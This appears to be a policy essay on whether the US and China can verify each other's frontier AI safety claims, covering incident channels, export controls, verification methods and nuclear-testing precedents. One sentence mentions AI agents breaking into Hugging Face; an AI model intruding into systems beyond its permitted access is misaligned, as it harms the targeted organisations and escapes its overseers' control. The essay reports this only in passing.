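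Both governments fear what other people might do with the technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and that Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a speech in July to AI safety. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government will do, but a criminal with a good hacking model or a terrorist with a new pathogen could plainly hurt both countries.

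This fear gives each government a good reason to check its own developers and a much weaker reason to let a rival check them. A Chinese drug firm that turns away an American inspector loses sales, but an AI developer in either country would lose almost nothing by turning away the other country's inspectors.

The two sides also want different things. China can't test the best American models by downloading them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The United States can already test most Chinese models this way, but it lacks information about how Chinese developers behave. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and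 China explore alert system for AI safety*).

China could in principle exchange its developers' training records for access to American models, but a firm that had copied Fable would be handing over the evidence against itself. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda altogether, because it is politically impossible in Washington.

### What the two governments have agreed

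China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's commerce ministry later said the first round took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed at that round that the two countries set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

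A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House's account, which calls the technology "super intelligence", doesn't define an incident (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). By 17 November the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

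An incident channel carries only what one government decides to report, and the other government has no way to find out what was left out, so the channel does not provide verification. The 2007 drug agreement had a similar duty to warn, but the FDA still had to send investigators to learn anything about the heparin suppliers.

The channel could still be useful in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, and that agreed contacts and categories of incident would help them establish facts and intentions early. Earlier hotlines have a poor record, though. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI hotline would also be harder to use quickly, because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does.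 When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the US government couldn't have warned China until the companies told it what had happened.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create the direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their achievement as an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention neither shared testing nor the channel.

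The military pledge goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A foreigner could hardly check whether an officer had really considered a strike or simply approved the software's recommendation. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

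### Who would do the checking?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two governments would struggle even if both were willing, because the people in each country who can test a frontier model have little power over it. The paper calls this the expertise-authority gap.

Among American agencies, CAISI has the most experience testing models but can't order a developer to do anything. The National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington, but its remit is intelligence and cyber operations, so it would be an odd partner for Chinese scientists. The June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and this too is voluntary. The exception is the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret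 setting since April 2024.

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market through its filing system, but it specialises in controlling information. Bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test for dangerous abilities but have no power to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would complicate even an exchange of test software. The foreign ministry, which leads on international AI talks, can't direct any of the others.

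Drug regulation had no such gap, because the FDA both employs inspectors and can stop imports. China's drug regulator could also inspect a factory and close it.

The two governments' talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 are a disputed example of the gap. Nothing lasting followed. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the technical experts the Americans sent and the diplomats the Chinese sent, but Asia Society describes the American team as generalists too. If Asia Society is right, neither team could have settled how to test a model.

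The argument is sound but incomplete, because it explains slow progress better than refusal. Britain's institute has tested many frontier models without legal powers, and Trump and Xi could each give a testing body more authority within months if they wanted to. Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental.

### From a promise to a claim that someone can check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, addresses the practical problem. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit group, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three approaches, which it treats as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

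The first step is easy to underrate. Suppose both governments promise that their developers will test new models for help with biological weapons. Nobody can check a promise in that form. A checkable version might be that the model whose weights have a particular hash refused at least 95% of an agreed set of requests before its release. The three approaches would then look roughly like this:

| Approach | How it might check the claim | What the rival would see | Main weakness between rivals |
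|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | An auditor reads the test logs and interviews staff | A good deal about how the company works | The auditor may be a spy, or the host may treat one as a spy |
| Proof | The developer supplies a mathematical proof of the score | The score and little else | A true score on a poor test |
| Infrastructure | Chips or devices in the data centre record which model ran | Depends on the device, possibly details of the hardware | Each side distrusts the other's chips |

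The approaches have different weaknesses, so using two together would help. A proof could establish the score without exposing the weights, and an auditor could confirm that the company had not quietly discarded nine earlier versions of the test. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and contact with officials and companies.

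They also want the two countries to do some of the research in a way both can trust. Software that one side wrote alone would be nearly useless for checking the other, which would suspect a backdoor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of joint research by how likely each is to advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable subjects, though they still carry a risk of leaks and backdoors.

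### Would an evaluator's access count as an export?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

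The answer for a foreign evaluator would therefore depend on the kind of access. The table compares the draft with the American order that shut off Mythos and Fable in June.

| What a foreign evaluator does | American order of June 2026, since withdrawn | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends questions to a hosted model | Needed a licence | Not covered |
| Downloads published weights | Did not arise, as both models were closed | Exempt |
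| Runs unreleased weights on computers abroad | Needed a licence | Probably covered, if the model is on the list |
| Examines the weights inside the developer's country | Needed a licence | Unclear |

The Chinese draft is the more permissive of the two on black-box testing, but not on deep access. A Chinese developer that sent a closed model to an enclave in London would be deploying it overseas, even if nobody there could read the weights. The last row is unclear because China's Export Control Law of 2020 also treats supplying a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, and that seems to cover a foreigner visiting an office in Hangzhou. It is uncertain whether the ministry would apply that rule to an evaluator who examines a model but takes nothing away.

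An outside test of GLM-5.3 would have been most useful during the two weeks when Z.ai held back the weights, but the exemption for public technology doesn't cover a model that is not yet public.

Either government could fix this with little sacrifice by exempting safety tests that run under agreed conditions and release only the results. The Chinese ministry said that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Such an exemption would fit that aim, and the ministry's willingness to grant it would show whether the statement was sincere.

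### Why narrow checks might work

Rivals can agree on a check without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The drug trade supports the general point. The FDA inspects Chinese plants because it doesn't take the manufacturers' word.

A narrow check also reveals very little. If a test in a sealed enclave releases only "pass" or "fail", it reveals at most one bit of information. The weights of a model with 744 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, come to about 6 trillion bits, so even a thousand such tests couldn't leak them. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, explaining that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing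 nothing about a model's weights or data. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major American developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

(One bit can still be worth having. If an American model passed a test of some new kind of attack, Beijing would learn that the attack was possible.)

Asia Society suggests that biological, nuclear and radiological risks may be the easiest subjects for a first check, because neither government wants third parties to gain abilities in these areas, while accusations of hacking make cyber much more sensitive. This seems right about the politics, but good test questions about pathogens are themselves dangerous, so the two sides would probably have to start by exchanging methods and keep their questions secret.

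The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The treaty that set the limit was signed in 1974 but did not come into force until 1990, with new rules for checking compliance.

### Why they might not

The best argument on the other side also comes from the history of nuclear testing. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, points out that underground tests were the ones that needed intrusive verification.

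AI could easily go the same way. The claims that are easy to check, such as a model's score on an agreed test, are rarely the ones that worry a rival most. Washington would want to know whether a Chinese developer has a secret model or is working for the army, and Beijing would want to know the same about American companies. A test that reveals only a yes or no could not answer these questions. An inspector would have to search nearly everything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the two countries to lead a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, but they concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

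Even a modest request for access can look like an attempt to steal. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology. Chinese officials, who also have a spying law to consider, would view an American's request for Z.ai's training logs in much the same way.

The United States also has no obvious way to penalize a Chinese AI developer. When the FDA finds false records at a Chinese drug plant, it can block imports of the plant's drugs. The most valuable thing the United States could withhold from a Chinese AI developer is advanced chips, and it already withholds the best ones. It could offer to relax these limits in exchange for cooperation, but in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the talks must not be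 used for that kind of bargaining, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

The American government doesn't seem to want binding checks anyway. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance". A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into San Francisco would go well beyond what he warned against.

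On present evidence, the sceptics are right about developers' conduct. An agreement that depended on finding hidden models would require more access than either side is likely to give, and a weak version could be worse than no agreement if people relied on it. The case for narrow checks is stronger, as long as nobody treats them as proof that a rival is behaving well.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and the two share ways of testing for dangerous abilities. He would favour sharing a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Talks about such testing would show whether Chinese officials understood the risk and had thought about how to test for it, though they wouldn't prove that the officials were telling the truth.

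The two countries could go one step beyond talking without opening any offices. An American and a Chinese laboratory could download the same open-weight model, test it separately by an agreed method, and compare the results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did this with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Companies would not have to reveal anything, inspectors would not need visas, and the weights would already be public under both countries' export rules. Chinese experts proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks around the time of the May summit, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The comparison would not cover closed models, but each side would learn whether the other's testers were competent, as the FDA first set out to do with the Europeans.
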